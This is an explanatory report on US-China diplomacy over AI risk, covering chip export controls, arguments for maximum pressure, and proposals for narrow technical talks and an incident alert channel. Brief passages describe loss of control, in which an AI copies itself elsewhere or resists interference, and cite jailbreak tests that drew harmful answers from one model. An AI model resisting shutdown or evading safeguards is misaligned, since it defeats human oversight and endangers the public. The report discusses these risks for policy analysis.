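# US-China talks on AI risk: targeted dialogue or maximum pressure

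## The two governments and the choice before them

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their governments treat developing the technology as a contest, but since 2023 they have also talked, on and off, about its dangers. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and an alert channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Meanwhile, the US government restricts the sale to China of the specialised chips that AI runs on, to keep American developers ahead.

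People who work on AI policy in the United States disagree about how to combine these two policies. Some favour maximum pressure, which means tightening the chip restrictions, closing the loopholes and using the resulting wider American lead as leverage over Beijing. Others put more hope in targeted dialogue, meaning official talks on a short list of dangers both countries face, excluding trade and chips.

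### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single model can write software and answer questions about chemistry, and many can now act as "agents", working through long tasks on a computer unattended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading American models. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and making small changes to those numbers until the output improves. Training can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to millions of users takes additional computing power. The computing power used for both is usually called compute.

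Some developers keep a model's parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and a person with moderate skill can train away its safeguards. Nobody can recall it once it is published. Chinese companies have published many of their best models, which trail the best American ones by only months, so safety talks that left out open weights would miss much of the risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the September talks that he expected them to cover both open and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

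Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has applied them to sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

Chips are easier to withhold than most of the other ingredients of AI. Research ideas spread through papers and the people who know them, and a rival can imitate a finished model by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chips are physical objects that a frontier developer needs in enormous numbers and that very few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. American technology is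 used throughout this supply chain, which gives Washington legal power over even foreign firms.

Hardware controls give Washington only limited leverage. They do not automatically stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in a data centre abroad, which requires no chip imports. They also provide leverage only as long as Beijing wants the goods. The Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and Beijing then held up the purchases. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described a split behind the delay between China's top AI firms, which want the compute, particularly for work that no domestic chip can yet handle, and security officials, who fear that buying American chips would deepen China's dependence.

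China can also restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, whose supply it dominates. It had suspended its controls on them until November 2026 under a trade truce, and in September the two presidents endorsed an extension of the truce's terms. Any proposal to tighten chip controls has to account for possible retaliation. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argued that every control now invites retaliation, and that both hurt private firms and allies.

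### Dangers in common, and dangers from each other

Rivals share an interest in preventing a harm when each would be worse off if the harm struck the other. Much of what Washington and Beijing fear about AI does not meet this condition, but some of it does. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* cites a Wall Street Journal report from the spring of 2026 that the two governments were weighing talks on unexpected model behaviour, autonomous military systems and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Both governments have since raised a fourth shared risk, loss of control.

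Misuse by non-state groups is the easiest risk to picture. A criminal gang or terrorist cell could use a capable model to find flaws in a bank's or hospital's software, or to get help making a dangerous pathogen. Neither government controls these groups, and an epidemic would cross borders. Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities, turned the hacking threat from a talking point into a practical worry. The company released it only to a limited group. Bessent said in May that the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to patch their vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese networks run much of the same software.

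AI systems can cause accidents by doing things their operators did not intend. An agent with access to a power grid might cut supply, or a set of trading agents might sell into a falling market, and the damage may spread across borders through finance and the internet. Between rivals, an accident can also look like an attack. If a malfunctioning Chinese agent began probing American networks, officials in Washington would not know in the first hours whether it was an attack. A call from Beijing would help, provided they believed it. In September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security, and he spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

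Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike in an ordinary accident, they can't switch the system off, perhaps because it has copied itself elsewhere or works to prevent interference. No such catastrophe has happened, and researchers disagree widely about how likely one is. But if one did happen, it would matter little which country's company had trained the model. Both governments now acknowledge this shared danger in public, at least in outline. Xi called in November for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nine days earlier, Bessent had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation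 and competition* (2026).

Military miscalculation differs from the other risks because here the two countries are preparing to fight each other. Both militaries are putting AI into weapons and into the systems that sift intelligence for commanders. A system might misread a radar track or an exercise, and machines that respond in seconds leave people little time to catch the mistake. Both governments want to avoid a war that neither chose. That shared interest is narrower than their interest in stopping a pathogen, and each government also strongly wants to have the better weapons.

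With the other fears, relief for one government is a loss for the other. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). American officials worry about Chinese military power, espionage and the theft of American technology. In the DigiChina forum, Lee describes a similar fear in Beijing that American firms might build very capable cyber tools and deny China access to them, leaving its telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed.

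In practice the two sorts of fear overlap, and cyber risk involves both. The skill that lets a model find a flaw for a bank to fix also lets an intelligence service break in. Triolo suggested that Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. A sceptic in the Pentagon would see that as helping to harden networks that American spies may one day need to enter. The two governments can therefore agree that a harm is shared and still find that a particular remedy helps one at the other's expense, which is a large part of why the list of topics for talks tends to be short.

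### Who speaks for each government

The Treasury leads on the American side. Bessent runs the talks alongside Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. A senior official explained the choice to Curi and Caputo by calling the pair "the point guys on China". Both were already negotiating with Beijing about tariffs.

The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips can be exported to China. When CNBC asked Bessent in May about licences for the H200, he said he knew nothing about them and that Commerce made such decisions, according to The Daily Signal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led discussions on AI at a G20 meeting in September, but Bessent leads the talks with China. He therefore does not control the licences, which are what the Chinese most want to discuss.

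The National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy among the departments, played the larger part under President Joe Biden. Rush Doshi, one of its officials, led the earlier negotiations, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The council remains the natural place to settle a dispute between a department that wants the talks to succeed and one that wants controls to be effective.

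Vice-Premier He Lifeng heads the Chinese team, which includes Li Chenggang, a vice-minister of commerce and China's lead trade negotiator, and Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance who handled the early discussions about setting up a channel. The commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry also administers China's export controls, including those on rare earths, so Beijing's negotiators include the ministry that controls this source of leverage.

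China's foreign ministry led the delegation to Geneva in 2024 and still speaks for Beijing on global AI governance. In September, a reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, whether a dialogue between two countries was a sufficient framework. Guo welcomed the dialogue and said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

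Finance and trade officials are in charge of the talks, so responsibility for military risk falls largely to others. Beijing's list of outcomes from the September summit, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication, but separately from the item on AI. The governments also use different names for their talks. Beijing's list has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI in general, and does not imply the word's usual meaning of a system that surpasses human beings.

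### Talks, pressure and the mixtures

Washington has not chosen between talks and pressure, and within a single year of talks it has both kept and loosened chip controls. During the September negotiations, Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although reopening them has been Beijing's most consistent request, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The administration had already loosened one control by approving the H200. By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, analysts were pointing to "fresh US curbs on AI chips" as a test of the détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

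Some officials go further and regard pressure as the thing that makes talks possible. Bessent doubted in May that the two governments would be talking about AI at all if China held the lead, as The Daily Signal reported. Triolo's view of retaliation points the other way. The dispute is mostly about whether each policy helps or spoils the other, and it leaves Washington with roughly four options:

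1. Under pressure alone, Washington would tighten export controls to widen its lead and decline official talks on AI risk.
2. Under pressure with narrow talks, it would tighten the controls just the same but keep a channel open for incidents and a few shared dangers.
3. Under talks with controls left as they are, it would neither tighten nor loosen, and would put its effort into technical work with Beijing on those dangers.
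4. Under relaxed controls in return for cooperation, it would put chips on the table and sell China more of them in exchange for commitments on AI safety.

The second and third options are more alike than their supporters sometimes suggest. Both keep chips off the agenda and could produce the same alert channel, but they differ in what BIS does in the meantime. Only under the fourth would the two governments negotiate over the controls themselves. American policy in 2026 has moved between the second and the third. Nobody has reported a Chinese safety commitment in return for the H200 approval, so it doesn't appear to be a step towards the fourth.

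Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi agree to open government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first such talks.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 30 October 2025, Busan: Trump and Xi agree a trade truce that covers rare earths and some export controls.
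- 14–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to a new round of talks on AI safety.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree to set up the AI dialogue and the alert channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet again, with their dispute over AI chips unresolved.

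## The case for maximum pressure with a narrow safety dialogue

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has made the fullest case for tightening controls while keeping a narrow channel open to Beijing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the May 2026 Beijing summit, he advised Trump to work on the conditions that might make an AI safety agreement possible later, rather than seek one at the summit.

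During Trump's first term, McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control policy with Russia. Under Biden, he led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council, where he was deputy senior director for technology and national security from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*. In that job he helped run the chip export controls he now defends.

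### The five premises

McGuire's argument has five steps, though he doesn't set it out that way. The note after each step marks it as either a claim of fact, which evidence could settle, or a judgment about motive, which evidence can support but rarely settle.

1. Beijing fears falling behind the United States in AI more than it fears misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups. (Motive.)
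2. It uses safety talks to seek the technology it needs to catch up. (Motive.)
3. It distrusts arms control, and would treat any limit on its AI as arms control. (Mostly motive, though how well China has kept past agreements is a matter of fact.)
4. Nobody could verify an agreement made now. (Fact.)
5. Washington must therefore change the conditions Beijing faces before it discusses terms. (A conclusion, which rests on a forecast of how Beijing would react.)

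McGuire accepts that the two countries share some dangers, such as terrorists using a model to develop a biological weapon, and he thinks dealing with them will eventually take cooperation. His claim is about how Beijing ranks its worries, and as evidence he points to Chinese smuggling of American chips and to distillation, which he regards as theft. That conduct shows how badly China wants to catch up, but it is weaker evidence of the ranking, since a government can chase a rival's technology and also fear pathogens. Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague who interviewed McGuire for the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, had just come back from China with a different impression. The academics and company heads he met there were arguing about how to keep models in line with human intentions.

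The evidence for what Beijing wants from talks comes mainly from the 2024 meeting in Geneva. According to McGuire, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the two delegations in much the same way. Beijing's reasons for raising the controls have to be inferred from these recorded complaints, and a government that worries about accidents can still instruct its delegation to protest against sanctions.

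McGuire has more evidence on China's attitude to arms control. Leading strategists in China's armed forces have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions to Washington for helping to bring down the Soviet Union. Anyone can check what they wrote, but not how far Xi agrees with it. McGuire also argues that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he believes gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of what they had to prevent. He calls the 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions sensible but treats it as an exception, because he can think of no other military field where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

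The claim about verification is the easiest to test, because it depends partly on the engineering question of whether inspectors, satellites or devices on the chips could reveal a forbidden training run. McGuire gives the matter half a sentence and calls any agreement "impossible to verify". That is too sweeping, because a promise to telephone after an accident needs far less checking than a limit on the size of models.

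### Three routes to an agreement

If Beijing will not bargain in good faith under present conditions, something has to change them. McGuire sees three possibilities.

McGuire opposes loosening US controls, as Beijing asks, and letting China catch up, because the United States would then rely on Chinese goodwill both to keep the agreement and to refrain from turning China's newly powerful AI against American interests. On the podcast he said Biden's officials had already turned down a similar idea, in which the two countries would jointly manage the spread of AI. They thought they could secure a lasting lead instead, doubted that China would cooperate in good faith, and expected to hand over technology and get nothing for it.

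Another possibility is to leave policy as it is and wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. McGuire thinks this could work, noting that Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on crisis communications and nuclear testing only nine months after the Cuban crisis. He objects to the harm this approach risks, because nobody can ensure that a disaster big enough to persuade a government would also be easy to survive.

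That leaves maximum pressure, which for McGuire mostly means closing gaps in rules that already exist. He lists four ways in which Chinese firms still benefit from American technology:

- They buy some American AI chips legally.
- They use others by remote access to data centres abroad.
- They smuggle chips through third countries.
- They make their own with American chipmaking technology.

McGuire told Mallaby that no American law stopped a Chinese company from training a model entirely on an American firm's cloud service. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 interview, he said that Washington probably couldn't end distillation. But distillation replaces only part of the training process, so he would make the rest as hard as possible by cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power.

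In May, McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months and forecast that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He also estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese developers have more computing power than China produces because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips, and McGuire wants to cut those supplies.

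McGuire told Mallaby that even on the most generous assumptions, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, going by Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse within two years. He thought that if the United States did not sell China much computing power, China might not have enough at home by 2027 or 2028 to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

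If AI capability grows as fast as McGuire says, a lead of 18 or 24 months would matter much more than one of eight. He writes that AI models, which he calls the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, are doubling in capability every four months. Taken literally, that makes an eight-month lead worth a factor of four, an 18-month lead a factor of about 23, and a two-year lead a factor of 64. Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers only illustrate how a lead compounds. McGuire gave Mallaby a more practical reason. A country that trails by a few months may make up the difference by putting AI to use faster, but he doubts that any country could make up 18 months that way.

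He does not show how he arrived at 18 or 24 months, and no government has tried the policy that is supposed to produce a gap that large. His later estimates of the current gap barely changed. He put it at six to eight months at the end of July and at six months to a year in September. One would expect a steady gap if the loopholes stayed open, but it would also fit with the controls mattering less than he thinks.

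In the last step of his argument, McGuire expects China to value even modest limits on American systems once it faces a wide and growing gap and sees American AI as a profound threat. China would have little leverage over the terms, but he argues that it would probably keep them for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating and Washington would retaliate. He made the condition more explicit on the day Trump and Xi met in Washington, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that China must first conclude that it cannot catch up and had therefore better settle soon. He bases this on his reading of Cold War treaties, which he thinks rivals signed either at rough parity or after one of them had given up hope of winning.

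### What stays on the agenda

McGuire still wants American and Chinese officials to meet, but only to discuss AI safety, starting with their shared interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities. He offers no list of measures and doesn't expect much from the talks, though he thinks they could build relationships and prepare for serious negotiations later. In September he still thought it worthwhile for the governments to share their views of the risks, but he called an agreement on AI development "exceedingly unlikely" for now.

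The United States has to keep export controls out of the talks for two reasons. If Beijing comes to the talks to get technology, putting chips on the agenda will turn them into a negotiation about chips, as McGuire believes happened in Geneva. A concession on chips would also shrink the US lead that he expects to change Beijing's position.

The exchange would also favor China, which would receive hardware it could use for years in return for a promise the United States might be unable to verify. Washington could stop selling chips if China broke its promise, but McGuire pointed out to Mallaby that a halt in exports takes a few years to have its effect. The Carnegie Endowment also says Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal.

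### Objections to the logic

If fear of falling behind drives Beijing, a wider gap might make it try harder to catch up. McGuire answers that China races today because it thinks it can win, and that once it stops thinking so, the same fear becomes a reason to seek limits on American AI. This argument is coherent, but it requires a gap wide enough that Beijing gives up on winning, and he offers no particular reason to put that gap at two years rather than five. Pressure that falls short of that point could leave Chinese leaders more alarmed than they are now and just as determined to catch up.

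In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects nearly the opposite, that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second. He wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The threat works because Washington can withdraw it. McGuire wants his controls to stay because he thinks neither country should help the other build advanced AI, just as Washington and Moscow didn't help build each other's bombs during the Cold War. He therefore can't offer to lift them as a reward, which leaves the gap between the two countries as his only means of persuasion.

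Verification is another difficulty. McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but he expects Washington to police one later with better AI. Better tools might well catch more cheating, but he does not say what they would examine, and they would mostly help the country that had them. China would be signing to get limits on American systems when it was least able to tell whether the Americans were complying.

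McGuire's list of routes also omits one in which Washington keeps its present controls and puts real effort into technical talks. He equates the status quo with waiting for a disaster because he is sure that dialogue alone will not change Beijing's outlook. Anyone who thinks it might, even slowly, still has this option, so only readers who already share his judgment of Chinese motives will find his process of elimination persuasive.

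Mallaby suggested to McGuire that the Biden administration could have given priority in 2022 either to keeping AI from China or to keeping it from terrorists and rogue states, and that by choosing the first, it lost the partner it needed for the second. McGuire replied that no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build, and that this is true of China whether or not it can buy American chips. He cited the permissive action link as a precedent. It is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, and Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on it while they were opposed on almost everything else.

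McGuire's proposal for talks can be reconciled with his claim that Beijing puts catching up first. On his view of its motives, Beijing will refuse to slow down but might agree to measures that would barely affect its progress, and his agenda consists roughly of those. He also argues that pressure directly reduces the danger from terrorists. The best open-weight models come from China, so holding back Chinese developers limits how capable the models anyone can download will be.

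Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire by name for treating a dialogue on risk as an arms control negotiation aimed at limiting AI development. That fairly describes his long-term aim, but not what he wants from the talks now. The criticism does apply to his premises, most of which explain why China would refuse or break limits on its AI and have much less to do with whether it would share information about an accident.

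### Who else holds the view

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, took a similar position in a letter to Bessent, Lutnick and three other senior officials during the May summit. In the letter, which his office published in *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he called it naive to seek a "grand bargain" with China on AI. He wanted the United States to extend its lead, and above all to be first to build systems that outperform people at AI research, since those could improve themselves rapidly. But he thought it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with Beijing, and proposed a test for choosing the topics. If a policy would be worth the United States adopting alone for security reasons, even knowing that China might cheat, it is worth asking China to adopt it too.

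The test is a good answer to the verification problem. If Washington required American developers to guard their models' weights against theft by criminals, the United States would benefit whatever China did, and would benefit more if Chinese developers did the same. A cap on the size of training runs would fail the test, because China would pull ahead if it cheated. The test also rules out the mutual limits that McGuire hopes to reach one day, unless the United States would have accepted its share of them anyway.

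Support in Congress for keeping chips out of any bargain crosses party lines. In October 2025, before Trump met Xi in South Korea, a group of Senate Democrats led by Chuck Schumer urged him to keep export controls out of the negotiations, according to investingLive's *Senate Democrats warn Trump* (2025). Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips from China's military and surveillance agencies, has co-sponsors as politically distant as Elizabeth Warren and Tom Cotton, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged Trump in *Xi Comes to Washington* to reject any agreement that weakened the chip controls. He did not object to safety talks but advised officials to be sceptical of any guardrail they could not enforce or verify.

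Among company leaders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued longest and loudest for the controls. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the two countries stayed level, there would be "basically nothing" to stop both from pushing the technology forward. On this reasoning a lead makes AI safer, because the country in front can slow down without falling behind. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). By July his company was calling for tighter controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In an essay published in September, he asked the industry to slow down and asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from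 China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online replied in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that commercial interests lay behind Amodei's proposals. Anthropic does compete with the companies the controls would hold back, which is a reason to check his claims but does not make them wrong. A more interesting problem is that Amodei and McGuire would use the American lead differently. Amodei wants American developers to use some of it to proceed more cautiously. McGuire needs the lead to keep growing until Beijing loses hope, and every month that American companies use for caution shrinks it by a month.

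### The case against any talks

Some advocates of pressure see no use for even a narrow dialogue. Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, come close to this view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

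They think inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change. They want the United States to act without China's cooperation, developing AI as fast as possible and denying China chips, cloud access, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's control of key supplies has a "half-life" of five to ten years. The pair say that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this figure and the argument about inspection.

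Advocates of maximum pressure say that chips leak to China through false paperwork and cloud accounts, and take this as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty. But their own policy depends on stopping the same leaks. They can reply that American officials can inspect an exporter in Texas much more easily than a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but that is only a partial answer. A government able to track chips closely enough to keep them from China would have gone some way towards being able to verify an agreement about them.

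The likelihood of cheating is also a weak argument against an alert channel, because such a channel limits nobody's AI. Opposing all talks requires believing that talking is itself harmful. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, offered a reason to believe this in May, when he told Semafor that a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property and that he would be "very wary" of one. The risk depends on what officials disclose. Discussing how a particular model's safeguards work could give away something valuable, but a warning that an AI agent is out of control in a payment system need reveal very little about how its developer built it. Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the administration's plan for talks, and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details first.

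## The case for targeted technical talks

Other American analysts think narrow official talks are worth holding now, whatever happens to the chip controls. Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former State Department diplomat, made a detailed case for them at Brookings in July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks. They want specialists from the two governments to compare methods for testing AI models for danger and making them safer. Neither government would have to give anything up in return.

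### An exchange instead of a negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid the bargain of an arms control negotiation, in which each government accepts a limit only because the other does, and so has a reason to cheat and a need to inspect. Instead, American and Chinese officials would tell each other how they check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and each government would use whatever it found useful. Neither would make promises that the other had to verify. McGuire's doubts about Chinese compliance therefore mostly don't apply, but such an exchange also can't stop either government from doing something it is determined to do.

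Their model is the 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. As they read it, each government already had its own reasons for that policy, and the two negotiated only over when and how to announce it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the general approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects the most important decisions to be domestic ones, which each country makes for its own security regardless of the other. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus, and he admits that this approach may not be enough.

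MacCarthy and Schonander's opening agenda has three items:

- models that help people launch cyberattacks;
- models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use;
- unreliable models, whose invented facts, faulty code or bad advice could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

For each item, officials would compare ways of finding the danger before a company releases a model. One is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would also compare remedies, such as alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and controls that confine a model to a safe environment.

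The talks would exclude export controls and China's open-source policy. The reason for excluding the second is less obvious, given the risks of open weights. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to make open models more secure, but they would not press Beijing to restrict them. Chinese companies use these models to spread their technology at home and abroad, so Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold them back. Washington also encourages American developers to publish open models. The talks would also exclude access to the strongest American models. Chinese institutions could use Mythos to find flaws in their own networks, but Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Triolo that the idea is "politically radioactive".

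MacCarthy and Schonander also care a good deal about who attends, and they blame the mismatched delegations in Geneva for that meeting's drift into politics and trade. When they wrote, there was a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. They advised Washington to match his rank and to bring technical experts as well. Finance and trade officials ended up leading both teams, which makes technical experts even more necessary.

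In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) proposes that the US government work with American developers to prepare for the talks, because developers know the models best and can spot what would give away a secret. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes a role for the American national laboratories in unofficial dialogues, which it argues need more scientists.

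### How talking is supposed to reduce risk

The most obvious benefit of talks is information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the views of former officials, including Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures, and asked why the United States would cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploiting them. Her argument should appeal to people who distrust Beijing. But Chinese officials can read it too, and if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who say very little.

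Sheehan describes a more cooperative version. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously", the statement alone is worth little. But over several meetings, their counterparts can often tell whether they have thought hard about the danger and tried to build a safeguard against it, because technical detail is hard to improvise. He calls the result confidence in the other government's understanding, not its intentions. It helps Washington guess what Beijing might do but doesn't guarantee that the guess is right.

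Such knowledge could also make the race less intense. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about the other country's precautions to assume there are none, which gives them an excuse to skimp on their own. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would judge the talks by whether each government can see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. That would ease the race only if what they saw was reassuring. Thorbecke cites a finding by Concordia AI, a research group, that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the previous year. An American official who learned the details might become more worried.

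Talks could also keep an accident from looking like an attack. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a May 2026 interview by Ryan Hass, his Brookings colleague Kyle Chan proposed emergency channels that would help the two governments work out who was responsible during a live incident. A useful message would include something the recipient can check, because a real attacker would also deny attacking. It could give the addresses the traffic comes from and the time the operator expects to shut the system down. If the intrusion then stops on time, the claim that it was an accident becomes more believable.

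The governments also need roughly the same definition of an incident, or one will expect a warning that the other doesn't think to give. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests a common definition as a subject for joint work. At a Brookings discussion on 6 October 2026, Chan proposed starting smaller, with "selective sharing", according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Officials would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave the rules on disclosure for later. This would take very little effort, and it would let the people who must one day judge an urgent warning practise on cases that are no longer urgent.

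The argument for compatible testing begins with a finding from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compared 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. It found that both countries wanted developers to test their models but had different tests in mind. American policy focused on how much a model would add to a person's ability to build a weapon. A Chinese state-linked think tank put hazardous chemicals in the same class of illegal content as gambling and pornography. A model could do well on a test for illegal content by refusing to produce forbidden text, yet still help a patient user who asked for one harmless-looking step at a time.

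The mismatch may have narrowed since Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, because much of their American material came from a Biden executive order that has since been rescinded. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models across seven areas of extreme risk, according to Christina Knight and Scott Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. American testers would therefore have Chinese counterparts to talk to, which was less clear in 2024.

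Differences in standards matter because attackers can choose their model, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". A criminal refused by an American model can try a Chinese one, so both countries are only as protected as the weaker safeguard allows. Knight and Singer cite US government tests of R1-0528, an older DeepSeek model, in which standard tricks for getting round safeguards drew harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. With shared test methods, Chinese regulators would see this gap on a measure they had helped to choose, though the tests wouldn't fix the model.

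MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, also sees a commercial use for common tests. He expects that without security guarantees, each country will end up banning the other's models, although many American companies rely on Chinese ones. He wants independent auditors to certify all models against common standards for cyber risk, bioweapons and loss of control, and sees the talks as a first step towards that. This plan is somewhat at odds with the exchange he and Schonander proposed on the same day, in which nothing is at stake. Under his certification scheme, American hosting sites would have to turn away a foreign open model that failed the US tests, so Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether comparing methods would lead to such restrictions.

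The last claimed benefit is having working contacts before a crisis. Writing in Townhall (2026) during the May summit, Mark Beall asked the presidents for only one sentence acknowledging shared AI risk and a designated counterpart in each government with the authority to build on it. In an emergency, each counterpart would already know whom to call and have some idea of whether that person understands the technology and can get a decision.

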